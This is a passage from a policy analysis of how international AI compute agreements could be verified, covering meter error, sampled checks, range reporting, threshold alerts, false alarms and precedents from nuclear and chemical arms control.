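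| Monthly error | Limit for one month (FLOP) | Limit for a year, independent errors (FLOP) | Limit for a year, constant bias (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 3.6 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 4.3 × 10^25 |
| 2% | 7.2 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 8.6 × 10^25 |
| 5% | 1.8 × 10^25 | 6.2 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| 10% | 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 4.3 × 10^26 |

At the example facility, totals with a 2% error can reveal an undeclared run of 10^26 FLOP within a year, though only narrowly if the error is all bias. If the error is 5% and all bias, the inspector would probably miss the run. Most of the inspector's effort should therefore go into finding biases. The inspector can run a job of known size on the site's own chips and compare it with the meter readings, although a host that knows the timing of the test could behave differently during it.

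Secret runs are easier to hide at bigger sites, because the detection limit is a percentage of the site's total compute and the treaty threshold is a fixed number. At a site five times as powerful, 2% error gives a monthly limit of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A secret run of 10^26 FLOP spread over eight months or more would fall below the detection limit even if the errors were independent, and a constant bias would hide it if it were spread over just three. The inspector would want smaller errors at the largest sites, or separate totals for parts of them, which the host has good reason to resist. Testing many sites every month also produces more false alarms, which is a more serious problem for threshold alerts.

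### Equal totals, different work

However good the meters are, a facility total does not show what the compute was used for. Two sites can report 9.1 × 10^25 FLOP for the same month when one used all of it to answer chatbot users and the other used all of it to train a single model that will pass the limit in another three days.

The same goes for many rules that states might want. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists claims that verification tools might have to support, such as that a group of chips does only inference, that it runs one specific model that has passed certain tests, or that training follows agreed code and data. A host could make any of these claims false without changing its facility total.

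In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya expects that a treaty that checks only aggregates, such as a model's total training FLOP or the split between training and inference, won't be enough to guard against covert development or deployment. He wants evidence that can identify every pass of data through a model, because an inspector could then, in principle, check compliance with any rule the parties agree on.

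His argument is strongest for the rules he has in mind, which include keeping models' written reasoning readable to humans, approving each model before use, and banning uses such as covert influence campaigns. A FLOP total is almost no help in checking compliance with those rules. The reference agreement, however, restricts an amount of computation, and a total measures something close to that.

The objection still partly applies, because a host can lie about what the total contains. Suppose the host of the example facility does 2 × 10^25 FLOP of inference in a month, declares 3 × 10^25, and uses the difference for a secret training run. The declared and measured totals match, and the run reaches 10^26 FLOP in ten months.

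One answer is to pair the total with sampled checks, using the secured computers on which Baker and colleagues would repeat portions of the declared work. The total then shows that nothing large happened besides that work. In the example, a third of the declared inference is fictitious. If the inspector picks records at random, in proportion to the computing they claim to represent, the chance of hitting at least one fake in k checks is

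1 − (2/3)^k,

which is 96% after eight checks. If only a tenth of the declared work were fake, 95% would take 29 checks, and for a hundredth it would take 299.

These figures assume that a fake always fails the check, which may be too optimistic. Baker and colleagues list testing for code and data designed to fool partial re-execution as an open research problem. Sampling also gives up some of the privacy that made totals attractive. Repeating a piece of work requires the model and the data, so the host has to bring both into an environment that the inspector trusts, even if the only output is "pass" or "fail".

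Cankaya also proposes sampling. His system records everything, lets the host keep the records after sealing them with commitments, and challenges a random subset. He argues that this works against a host that wants to stay undetected, since such a host fails if the inspector catches it even once. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *A System Overview for Near-Term Low-Trust AI Compute* was skeptical that this holds when the system relies on AI inspector agents to spot forbidden uses instead of a hard FLOP limit or a list of approved models. That is a reason to prefer rules about quantities where they are sufficient, since a single check is much more useful when the parties have agreed on what a mismatch means.

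For the reference agreement, a facility total plus sampling seems reasonable, and Cankaya's fuller record seems to be more than the rule needs. States that later wanted to restrict how models are used would need much of that record.

### Published shares and an auditor

Dean and Larsen want AI companies to publish percentages every two weeks, using aggregates, sampling and an outside auditor. Each company would keep logs that link each research job to any AI agent that started it or was started by it. The logs would also include the transcript of each customer's query, unless the company has agreed not to keep that customer's data.

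The company would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit and estimate how many chips were idle. It would then sort the jobs, partly with AI and partly by hand, according to whether they make its models more capable. Dean and Larsen admit that this distinction is hard to define.

Alongside the percentages, the company would publish its chip conversion ratios, its method, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve and an estimated error rate. It would also describe about 30 projects drawn at random, in proportion to the computing they used, from the research it classifies as not improving capabilities. If a tenth of that computing were mislabelled, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project, though someone would still have to recognise it from the description.

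Dean and Larsen think the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They claim that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even then. They published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and they say they "are not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal, so the 6% is best read as a target.

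An error of 6% is small compared with the change they want to verify. In their example of a slowdown, research that improves capabilities falls from 64% of the company's computing to 19%, while serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. But the error is large compared with the limit in the reference agreement. If 6% of the computing at the example facility went unaccounted for, the missing amount would be 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP a month, or 6.5 × 10^25 a year. A company with ten such sites could hide more than six times the declaration threshold in a year.

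Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, writes that the auditor has to confirm both that the computing it can see follows the claimed allocation and that no computing happens outside its view. The company's own logs are a weak defence against hidden computing. A facility total from independent meters would help, because a job missing from the logs still draws power. It would also help check whether chips reported as idle really are. The 7% of chips that the company in Lifland's example reports as idle could do 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP a month at the example facility, which is close to the detection limit for a 2% error.

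The scheme relies on domestic law for its penalties. Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosures in the safety frameworks that companies publish under SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, and later move them into financial disclosures, where misreporting carries real liability. This would do little to reassure a rival state, because the government enforcing the law might be taking part in the cheating.

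### Reporting in ranges

A host that accepts totals may still want to report them as ranges, as states have done for some chemicals under the Chemical Weapons Convention since it entered into force in 1997. The convention's Annex on Chemicals sorts chemicals into three schedules by how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them. Under its Verification Annex, states declare less precise figures where legitimate production is large. For Schedule 2 chemicals, which industry makes in modest quantities, they declare the amounts that each plant site produced, processed and consumed. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, a First World War poison gas now used to make plastics. For these, and for most other organic chemicals, states declare each site's output only as a range.

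| Chemicals | Annual production ranges for a plant site |
| --- | --- |
| Schedule 3 | 30–200 tonnes; 200–1,000; 1,000–10,000; 10,000–100,000; over 100,000 |
| Other discrete organic chemicals | Under 1,000 tonnes; 1,000–10,000; over 10,000 |

The ranges widen as production grows, so a site making 20,000 tonnes of phosgene a year and one making 90,000 report the same range. One boundary is at 200 tonnes, above which sites making a Schedule 3 chemical are subject to routine inspections, so the range shows whether a site is over that threshold without giving its exact output.

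For data centers, ranges would serve the same purpose well. Sites in the lowest band could go unvisited, while those in the highest could get meters and inspectors. But a range would be a poor substitute for a total when subtracting declared uses. With the four equal bands described earlier, suppose the example facility reports the top one, 54 to 72 million chip-hours, and declares uses that add up to 55 million. Up to 17 million chip-hours could be unaccounted for. At 35% utilization that is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP a month, which is three times the detection limit for a single reported figure with a 2% error and enough for a secret run to pass 10^26 FLOP in under five months.

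The chemical treaty avoids this difficulty because its inspectors visit the plant and look at the equipment and records instead of relying on subtracting one range from another. A compute agreement could get a similar effect by doing the subtraction with exact figures inside the data center and reporting only the band the remainder falls into, for instance below 8% of the site's output, 8% to 20%, or above 20%. The inspector would keep most of the detection power of the exact total without seeing the total, but would have to trust the device that did the subtraction.

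## Alerts sent only when a threshold is crossed

With only two bands, a report on the unexplained remainder becomes a threshold alert. The inspector learns only whether the remainder is above or below an agreed line, and so has very little information to work with when an alert fires.

### What an alert consists of

An alert has five parts: the quantity the device measures, the limit, the time window, the rule for firing and the recipient. For the reference agreement, the device might measure the computing that the host's declarations leave unexplained over 30 days. The limit might be 4.7% of the site's output, which a compliant host would exceed by chance 1% of the time if the measurement error were 2%. The device could fire after one 30-day window over the limit, or only after two in a row. The alert would go to the joint secretariat, and the host would want a copy at the same time.

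The device's alert threshold differs from the treaty limit of 10^26 FLOP per training run because a meter can't attribute operations to individual runs. At the example facility, 4.7% of a month's output is about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, only 4% of the treaty limit.

There are four main kinds of quantity to choose from.

| Quantity | Example of an alert | What it catches | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
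| Chips present | More chips on site than the host declared | Undeclared hardware at a known site | Anything the host does with declared chips |
| Computing rate | Unexplained work above 5% of the site's output | A fast secret run, soon after it starts | A slow run that stays under 5% |
| Cumulative FLOP | Unexplained work that adds up to 10^26 FLOP within a year | A slow run that keeps going | A fast run, until it is nearly finished |
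| Sudden change | Activity up by a quarter since the day before | A rapid switch of the site to new work | Gradual growth |

Rate and cumulative alerts partly make up for each other's gaps. At the example facility, a secret run on a tenth of the capacity would take 11 months to reach 10^26 FLOP, but it would exceed the 5% rate threshold on its first day. A run on 4% of the capacity would stay under that threshold and take 27 months, so a cumulative count covering one year would also miss it. A longer window would catch it, but would also include more of the host's small, legal experiments in the total.

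Alerts on sudden change are the worst for privacy, because a product launch, a power failure or a national emergency could set one off, and a rival would want to know about any of these events.

### Thresholds in law and in proposals

Existing legal thresholds are based on operation counts but involve no measuring device. The reference agreement takes its 10^26 FLOP figure from the 2023 US order, which has since been revoked. That order also required companies to report any computing cluster with a theoretical top speed above 10^20 FLOP per second, which happens to be the top speed of the example facility. California's SB 53 still uses 10^26 to define the models it covers.

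The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since August 2025. Developers count the FLOP themselves, and the study recommends that they notify the Commission when they commit resources to a run, before training starts. An alert from a meter would come after the computing had happened.

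The strictest figures come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt progress towards AI that far exceeds human abilities. No government has adopted the treaty. Scher and colleagues say the political will does not exist, and they describe their numbers as best guesses.

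| Source | Limit | What applies above it | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US executive order, 2023 | 10^26 operations for a model; 10^20 FLOP per second for a cluster | Report to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP for a model | Notification, testing and security duties | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| MIRI draft treaty, November 2025 | 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster | The chips must be in a monitored facility | Proposal |
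| MIRI draft treaty | 10^22 FLOP for a training run | Advance report, approval and monitoring | Proposal |
| MIRI draft treaty | 10^23 FLOP for further training of an existing model | Ban | Proposal |
| MIRI draft treaty | 10^24 FLOP for a training run | Ban | Proposal |

The draft's limits on chips and on training runs support each other. At 35% utilization, 16 H100s would need nearly six years to do 10^24 FLOP, so anyone who wanted to break the ban in a reasonable time would need a cluster big enough to require monitoring. To keep developers from lowering their operation count by using less precise numbers, the draft would require a party to count either the equivalent number of 16-bit operations or the total number in whatever format it used, whichever is higher.

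Alerts alone could not enforce these limits at a large site. The example facility does 10^24 FLOP in about eight hours, and 10^22 in under five minutes. A banned run of 10^24 FLOP would be about 1% of the site's monthly output, within the 2% measurement error. Scher and colleagues rely on inspectors instead, which would require a host to disclose far more than a monthly total. The host would have to give the treaty's technical body access to the code and data for any run above 10^22 FLOP, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing.

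### Chips that raise the alarm themselves

The chip itself could also do the measuring. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) proposed "chip-based reporting", in which AI chips would detect forbidden uses, such as too many chips connected together, and report them automatically. They would put the mechanism in the firmware and drivers, the software closest to the hardware. The chip maker usually writes this software, so fewer outsiders could change it.

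The nearest precedent they found was a line of graphics cards that Nvidia introduced in 2021. The cards' firmware and drivers detected Ethereum mining, a way of earning cryptocurrency, and slowed it down. The cards sent no reports, so they are a precedent only for detection, and a discouraging one. Nvidia mistakenly released a driver that lifted the restriction on one model, and by 2022 miners had software that got around it on the others.

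Wasil and colleagues considered chip-based reporting a promising but long-term goal. They noted that chips already in circulation lack a reporting mechanism, and they listed modified firmware and cleverly distributed training as ways to evade one.

### Why silence needs a signature

If a device reports only violations, an inspector who receives no message can't tell a compliant site from a broken sensor or a cut cable. The device therefore has to send messages on a fixed schedule, even when it has no violation to report. A cryptographic signature, which only the device's secret key can produce, shows that a message came from the device. A serial number and the time in each message prevent the host from resending an old report of compliance as a new one.

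The host usually controls the network connection, so if it can read an alert before passing it on, it can block the message and blame a power cut. Encryption can prevent this, provided the device gives the host the decryption key after delivery so the host can check that the device sent no extra information. The parties also have to treat long gaps in reporting as seriously as alerts, because otherwise a host in breach will always prefer a gap to an alert.

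Some gaps will be accidental. If 50 sites each send four messages a day and one in a thousand fails to arrive, the inspector faces 73 gaps a year. A short gap does little harm if the device keeps counting, since the next message covers the missing hours.

Inspectors of uranium enrichment plants have worked on the same problem. These plants spin uranium gas in centrifuges to raise the share of uranium-235 from 0.7% to the 4% or 5% that power reactors need, while weapons need about 90%. Goldston, Walker and Glaser (2016), in *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, calculated that secretly rearranging one of a large plant's eight units could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for about 17 bombs a month, so inspectors need to learn of such a change quickly.

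Plant operators are wary of sending out detailed data, so Goldston and colleagues suggest that each instrument send two bits, perhaps every six hours. One bit would give the instrument's state of health, and the other would mean either "nominal operation" or "human verification required". They stress that the idea needs much more analysis. At this rate, the 24 enrichment monitors in a plant of the size they studied would send 192 bits a day in total.

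They also point out that an operator could announce that a unit was shut for maintenance. Its instruments would all correctly report no activity while workers rearranged the pipes. The paper proposes extra detectors to catch the rearrangement, including cameras whose software reports changes without releasing pictures. A data center operator could also cite maintenance to explain why a hall's meters were switched off.

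Even a signed message proves only that the device is running and that its key is safe, not that the meter is attached to the right cable.

### What made go/no-go monitors work

Enrichment plants have also used real go/no-go alerts. In the 1990s the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) fielded a continuous monitor that could tell low-enriched gas, at about 4%, from highly enriched gas, at above 20%. It measured the gamma rays from uranium-235 and the pressure of the gas in the pipe. It then calculated the enrichment E:

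E = γ × K ÷ p

where γ is the gamma-ray signal, p is the pressure and K is a constant that technicians set by calibration.

Urenco, a European enrichment company, tested a version of the monitor on eight groups of centrifuges at its Capenhurst plant in England from July 1992. In *Developments in Safeguards as Applicable to Urenco's Enrichment Plants*, Baker, Dekker and colleagues (1994) report that it confirmed low-enriched uranium (LEU) whenever the centrifuges were running and detected the occasions when the gas stopped. They concluded that it would not wrongly report "LEU not confirmed", even with three standard errors added to each reading as a safety margin. This mattered to them because a false signal would create a lot of work for the operator and inspectors and cast unwarranted doubt on the plant. These are the operator's own findings from a trial, but much of the burden of false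 alarms would have fallen on Urenco.

The trial also revealed a calibration problem. On one group of centrifuges, uranium deposits on the pipe wall produced a signal more than twice as strong as the gas did, and technicians had to adjust the calibration constants after start-up.

The monitor's job was easy in one respect, because legal and illegal production were far apart. If a reading of 4% has a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, the 20% line is 80 standard errors away, and random error will not push a compliant plant's reading over it. The reference agreement has no such gap. A host may legally train a model with any amount of computing as long as it declares the run, so measurement error matters at every level.

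*New generation enrichment monitoring technology for gas centrifuge enrichment plants* (2008), a summary of work at Los Alamos National Laboratory, reports that the monitor was less accurate because plants treated gas density and pressure as confidential. The laboratory wanted the monitor's successor to measure quantities more precisely, with "virtually zero" false alarms. By 2020 the IAEA was using a newer online monitor, which Tyler describes in *Centrifuge Sentries* (2020). Inspectors had moved towards more detailed measurement inside the plant, but Goldston and colleagues' two bits show that detailed measurement doesn't require detailed reporting.

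### The arithmetic of false alarms

Frequent testing can produce many false alerts even at a low false alarm rate. At a 1% rate, testing 50 compliant sites every day would set off about 180 false alerts a year, or one every two days. Monthly testing would set off six a year.

The rate is also a poor guide to how far to trust any one alert, because violations may be much rarer than errors. Suppose that one site-month in 1,000 contains a violation, and that a monthly test has a 90% detection probability and a 1% false alarm rate. Out of 100,000 site-months, 100 contain violations, and the test detects 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 compliant site-months. Only about 8% of the alerts (90 of 1,089) are real.

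The parties could reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but they would miss more violations. The table assumes the same 2% measurement error as before, normally distributed. The violation uses 7.2% of the site's output, which a threshold with a 1% false alarm rate would detect 90% of the time.

| False alarm rate | Line, as a share of the site's output | Detection probability in one month | Share of alerts that are real |
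| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 4.7% | 90% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 6.2% | 70% | 41% |
| 0.01% | 7.4% | 46% | 82% |
| 0.001% | 8.5% | 26% | 96% |

The chance of detecting a secret run is higher than the monthly 46%, because the run has to continue for several months. At 7.2% of the example facility's output, it would need about 15 months to reach 10^26 FLOP. If each month's error is independent, the chance of at least one alert in the first six months is 97%. At a site five times as powerful, a run using the same share of output would finish in about three months, and the chance of an alert in that time is 84%. If the error is a constant bias, repeating the test helps much less.

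Adding a second instrument is often better than raising the threshold. Suppose the device sends an alert only if two independent meters, each with a 1% false alarm rate and a 90% detection probability, both exceed their thresholds. The false alarm rate drops to 0.01%, while detection falls only to 81%, and 89% of alerts are real. The host has to accept more sensors in the building, but the message is still one bit. Goldston and colleagues likewise want several independent signals before the IAEA calls a short-notice inspection. The meters must fail for different reasons, though, because two power meters that rely on the same wrong figure for FLOP per unit of electricity would make the same mistake.

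Nobody knows the true rate of violations, so two governments could receive the same alert and disagree about what it means. An inspector who thinks one site-month in 20 contains a violation would conclude from the original 1% test that an alert is 83% likely to be real, while one who thinks the rate is one in 1,000 would put the likelihood at 8%.

### The Threshold Test Ban dispute

The United States and the Soviet Union had a dispute of this kind over nuclear tests. In July 1974 they signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) recounts that the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and Secretary of State Kissinger raised it to 150 because the defense secretary insisted. Van der Vink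 and Paine think the final figure had more to do with protecting the American weapons programme than with what seismologists could measure.

American analysts estimated the size of Soviet tests from the seismic waves that reached distant stations. They used a formula of the form

M = A + B log q + bias correction

where M is the magnitude of the waves, q is the explosive yield in kilotons, and A and B are constants from earlier tests of known size. Those tests took place in Nevada and the Sahara, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. The rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan weakens them much less, so a bomb of the same size produces a stronger signal there. Without a correction, Soviet tests looked too big. The United States already had evidence of how large this effect could be. In 1965 it had set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska, and the Nevada formula put it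 at 300. With an error that large, any test above 40 kilotons would appear to break the 150-kiloton limit.

In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the evidence was ambiguous but that several Soviet tests were likely violations. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), from the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, treated the violations as fact. Evernden and Marsh, in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (1987), blamed the accusations on a failure to allow properly for the geology.

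According to van der Vink and Paine, a few estimates of Soviet test yields were still above the 150-kiloton limit even with the best available correction, but all were within the scatter expected if the Soviets were complying. Seismologists estimated that the seven largest Soviet tests from 1976 to 1982 were nearly the same size and close to 150 kilotons. If a country keeps testing right at the limit, random error alone will put about half of the estimates above it.

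In their paper, Van der Vink and Paine favour a complete test ban and accuse its opponents of exaggerating the uncertainty to delay it. But their account of the bias matches Evernden and Marsh's, and the Alaskan result is hard to explain any other way.

More data from the testing countries would have helped. The treaty's original protocol called for each side to give the other the yields of two tests at each geologically distinct site, so that analysts could calibrate the formula. The exchange was due on ratification, which the United States did not seek for years, so it took place only in 1988. Others wanted a different method. *Test ban compliance*, an article in the journal Science, reported the view that distant seismic stations were too inaccurate. It described an American alternative called CORRTEX, which measures the shock wave from a cable near the explosion and therefore required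 access to the other side's test site. Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed new verification protocols on June 1, 1990, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee, and the treaty entered into force that December.

A compute alert could go wrong in the same way if the parties calibrated it on one country's chips and used it on another's. The error would always be in the same direction for a given host, so it would look to the inspector like a pattern of cheating. To correct it, the host would have to reveal information about its chips' efficiency that data minimization is meant to protect.

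The test ban negotiators agreed to a "whoops" clause, under which one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations about them. A compute agreement covering 50 sites, each with a 1% monthly false alarm rate, would need a similar but larger allowance of about six alerts a year, and a host could try to hide a real violation among them.

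Better instruments would not have fully settled the matter, just as they could not settle the number of inspections in 1963. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, argues that no treaty is simply verifiable or unverifiable, because people with different views of the other side will disagree about which violations matter.

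### Staying just below the limit

The Soviet tests near 150 kilotons were legal, and a host may likewise legally train with just under 10^26 FLOP without declaring it. An evader might exploit this by splitting one large project into several pieces, each below the limit.

Banks have long dealt with customers who try to stay under a reporting threshold. US banks must report any cash transaction above $10,000, and some customers split a deposit into smaller ones to avoid the report. Congress made this practice, called structuring, a crime in 1986, even if the money is clean. Banks must also add up a customer's cash transactions on the same day, so splitting a deposit within one day doesn't avoid the report. For less obvious patterns, they file suspicious activity reports, which depend partly on the bank's judgment and not only on a fixed amount. Wasil and colleagues cite one such report that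 helped uncover an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million.

These remedies work because the bank can see the transactions below the limit and knows whose they are. An inspector who receives only alerts has neither advantage. A site at 1% of its threshold and a site at 99% send the same message, so the inspector can't look for an unusual number of sites just below the threshold. The inspector also can't add up the work done across sites. If ten sites each stay at 90% of their thresholds, together they do nine times as much unexplained work as one site is allowed, but the secretariat receives only ten messages reporting no alert. Monthly totals from the same sites would have shown the combined amount.

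One remedy is to add up the readings from all of a host's declared sites and compare the total with a limit, so that the inspector receives a single alert. The inspector would still have to know which sites belong together. MIRI's draft counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast connections between them, or are networked to do a job together. It also sets the limit at 16 H100-equivalents, partly to make it hard to train one model across many small clusters.

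### Limits that go stale

Better algorithms can make a fixed FLOP limit out of date within a few years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If L is the limit now, the computing needed for the same capability after t years is

L(t) = L ÷ 3^t.

On that trend, the capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 3.7 × 10^24 in three years. The example facility could then finish the run in little more than a day instead of 33 days. Even a monthly total with a 2% error would probably not reveal it, because such a total can reliably reveal only runs of at least 7 × 10^24 FLOP.

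Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, produced a 7.2-fold saving in compute on its own, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. A saving like that could undermine a limit before the parties had time to meet.

Lowering the limit is the right response only if the limit is meant to catch a certain level of capability. Erben and colleagues recommend using thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, whatever those models can do. For that purpose the limit would have to rise, because the computing used for the largest runs has roughly quadrupled each year. After three years, a limit of 10^26 would have to fall to 3.7 × 10^24 for the first purpose or rise to 6.4 × 10^27 for the second, which is more than 1,700 times as high. Erben and colleagues add that training computation has become a weaker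 guide to capability, partly because newer models gain ability by doing more computing when they answer a question.

Treaties therefore need a way to change the limit. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could change the FLOP limits immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

An inspector who can change the alert threshold can use it to extract information. Suppose the unexplained work at a site is steady and the inspector may move the threshold after each monthly message. The inspector could start at half the site's capacity and move the threshold up or down depending on the answer, halving the remaining range each time. After seven months, the inspector would know the host's figure to within 1% of capacity, apart from measurement error, from only seven bits. If the treaty fixes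 a schedule in advance, such as cutting the threshold to a third every January, neither side can choose the new threshold in response to earlier answers.

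## Information barriers in nuclear warhead verification

People will trust an alert only if they trust the device that produces it, and a host will accept that device only if the detailed readings stay inside. Nuclear weapons laboratories have worked on this problem for warheads since the late 1980s. Their main solution is the information barrier, equipment that measures sensitive data inside a sealed system and releases only an agreed result, often yes or no.

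### Why warheads are hard to inspect

US–Russian arms treaties have mostly limited missiles, submarines and bombers, and attributed a number of warheads to each, as *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) explains. This leaves out warheads in storage and nearly all short-range ones. If a treaty limited every warhead, inspectors would have to check individual weapons before they were dismantled. Otherwise a country could dismantle a dummy and keep the real warhead.

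Radiation measurements could distinguish a real warhead from a dummy, because plutonium and uranium emit gamma rays at energies that identify each isotope, and plutonium also emits neutrons. But the same measurements also help to reveal how the warhead was built. In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (2026), Kowitt, Moore and colleagues warn that leaked details such as miniaturization techniques could help other states or groups build better weapons, and could weaken the owner's confidence in its own deterrent. Many people also argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids such disclosure, according to *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026).

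Vaynman's claim that no change of method can help when the data needed for verification is itself secret seems to fit warhead verification exactly. Designers of information barriers have tried to get around this problem, since the inspector needs only a reliable answer to a question about the secret data, not the data itself.

### Inside an attribute system

One way to verify a warhead or its parts is to check for general properties, called attributes, that they should have. The United States, Russia and the IAEA took this approach in the Trilateral Initiative (1996 to 2002), which aimed to put plutonium from dismantled weapons under IAEA inspection. According to *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (Shea, 2001), the technique had to let inspectors measure weapon components with no possibility of learning design secrets, while still giving the agency credible, independent assurance.

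The parties settled on three attributes. The object had to contain plutonium, have a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1, and hold more than an agreed mass of plutonium. The ratio matters because weapon-grade plutonium is at least 93% plutonium-239, according to *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, published by VCDNP, a Vienna research centre on disarmament.

The device for testing these attributes became known as AVNG. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, describe the design. A measurement goes like this:

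1. The operator calibrates the gamma-ray detector, measures the background radiation, and checks the neutron counter with a known source. Switches are the only controls.
2. The operator places a sealed container in the shielded enclosure and shuts the door. A germanium detector records the energies of the gamma rays, and a second detector counts neutrons that arrive close together, as they do when a nucleus splits.
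3. Computers inside the barrier work out the isotopic ratio and the mass. They run fixed programs that nobody can rewrite, and they have no hard drives.
4. The computers compare each result with its threshold.
5. A one-way link carries the answers to a panel of lights, green for a pass and red for a fail.
6. When the power goes off, the readings vanish, because the system holds them only in volatile memory. If anyone opens the enclosure during a secret measurement, a separate circuit called the security watchdog cuts the power at once.

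The mass calculation shows why the intermediate data needs this protection. The neutrons come mainly from plutonium-240. If the neutron count indicates 231 grams of it, and the gamma rays show that plutonium-240 makes up 6.6% of the plutonium, the object contains 3.5 kilograms of plutonium in total. For a weapon component, these figures would be classified. Only three yes-or-no answers (three bits) leave the building.

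The thresholds also reveal some information. If every warhead passes a test for more than 2 kilograms, the inspector learns that each one contains more than 2 kilograms.

The information barriers released so little information that faults were hard to trace. Two American prototypes had intermittent problems that appeared only in secure mode, when no diagnostic information was available, and engineers spent a lot of time looking for the causes. Langner and colleagues suggested letting only the host read error codes, through a link that it could not use to tamper with the system.

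### Los Alamos, 2000, and Sarov, 2009

American scientists used the second of those prototypes in the Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration at Los Alamos on August 16, 2000. They measured a pit, the plutonium core of a nuclear weapon, in front of Russian officials. The system tested six attributes.

| Attribute | Test |
| --- | --- |
| Plutonium present | Several gamma-ray peaks characteristic of plutonium |
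| Isotopic ratio | Less than 0.1 plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 |
| Mass | More than 500 grams of plutonium |
| Age | Plutonium dating from before 1997 |
| Not an oxide | No combined neutron and gamma-ray signs of plutonium oxide |
| Symmetry | No bank of neutron detectors more than 15% from the average of all eight |

The United States had already declassified the fact that all its plutonium pits contain at least 500 grams of plutonium, so a green light for mass at that threshold revealed nothing new.

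The scientists first measured two unclassified samples with the full data displayed, then switched the display to lights only and measured the pit. Afterwards they remeasured one of the samples, chosen by the Russians, with lights only. According to *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)*, the pit had the declared weapon-grade characteristics and the test released no classified information. However, the equipment's owners ran the demonstration, and the system was not fully developed.

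AVNG took another nine years. The Trilateral Initiative ended before the device was finished, and VNIIEF, the Russian nuclear weapons laboratory at Sarov, completed it with American funding (Smith and MacArthur 2019, *AVNG*). The laboratory showed it to American observers over three days in June 2009 (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues 2010, *AVNG System Demonstration*).

The Americans could not enter the secure area, so they sat in a conference room and each afternoon watched a video of the morning's work. To check that the video was genuine, they telephoned the operators and asked them to smile and wave at particular moments. Each morning they also handed over an unpredictable object, such as an airline baggage tag, that had to appear in the video.

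The device showed the correct lights for all four items it measured: three specially made plutonium sources and an imitation that gave off neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. It also shut down correctly when the operators opened a door, cut the power or pressed the emergency stop.

The published schedule includes no measurement of a fourth source, which contained 2 kilograms of plutonium at a ratio of 0.10. This source would have been the hardest test because it was exactly on both thresholds, where measurement error would decide the colour of the lights.

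Only the 3.5-kilogram source should have passed all three tests, and it produced three green lights even though it was a test sample, not a weapon part. This is the main weakness of attribute tests. A host with spare weapon-grade plutonium could seal some in a container, present it as a warhead and pass. That mattered less for the Trilateral Initiative, whose purpose was to monitor plutonium, but it would be a serious gap in a treaty on dismantling warheads. The extra tests used at Los Alamos would make a fake harder to build, but not impossible.

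Yan and Glaser review these systems and two later ones in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*. In 2011, a Chinese weapons institute finished its own version, which tested six plutonium attributes. The UK–Norway Initiative built a gamma-ray system that checked whether plutonium was present and whether its isotopes met a declared threshold.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Norway may not acquire nuclear weapons, so Britain could not share warhead designs with it. The British-Norwegian team practised on a mock bomb called Odin, which contained cobalt-60 and sodium-22 in place of plutonium. The UK government (2010) described the project as the first attempt by a nuclear-armed state and one without nuclear weapons to collaborate on warhead verification. The project tested an information barrier and the cooperation needed to build one, but provided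 no evidence about how well the equipment would measure a real warhead.

### Comparing with a trusted reference

The template method replaces the list of attributes with a comparison. The device records a radiation "fingerprint" from an object that both sides accept as genuine, and checks whether each new object gives the same fingerprint. The two sides don't have to agree on what a warhead should contain, and the device doesn't have to report any of the warhead's properties.

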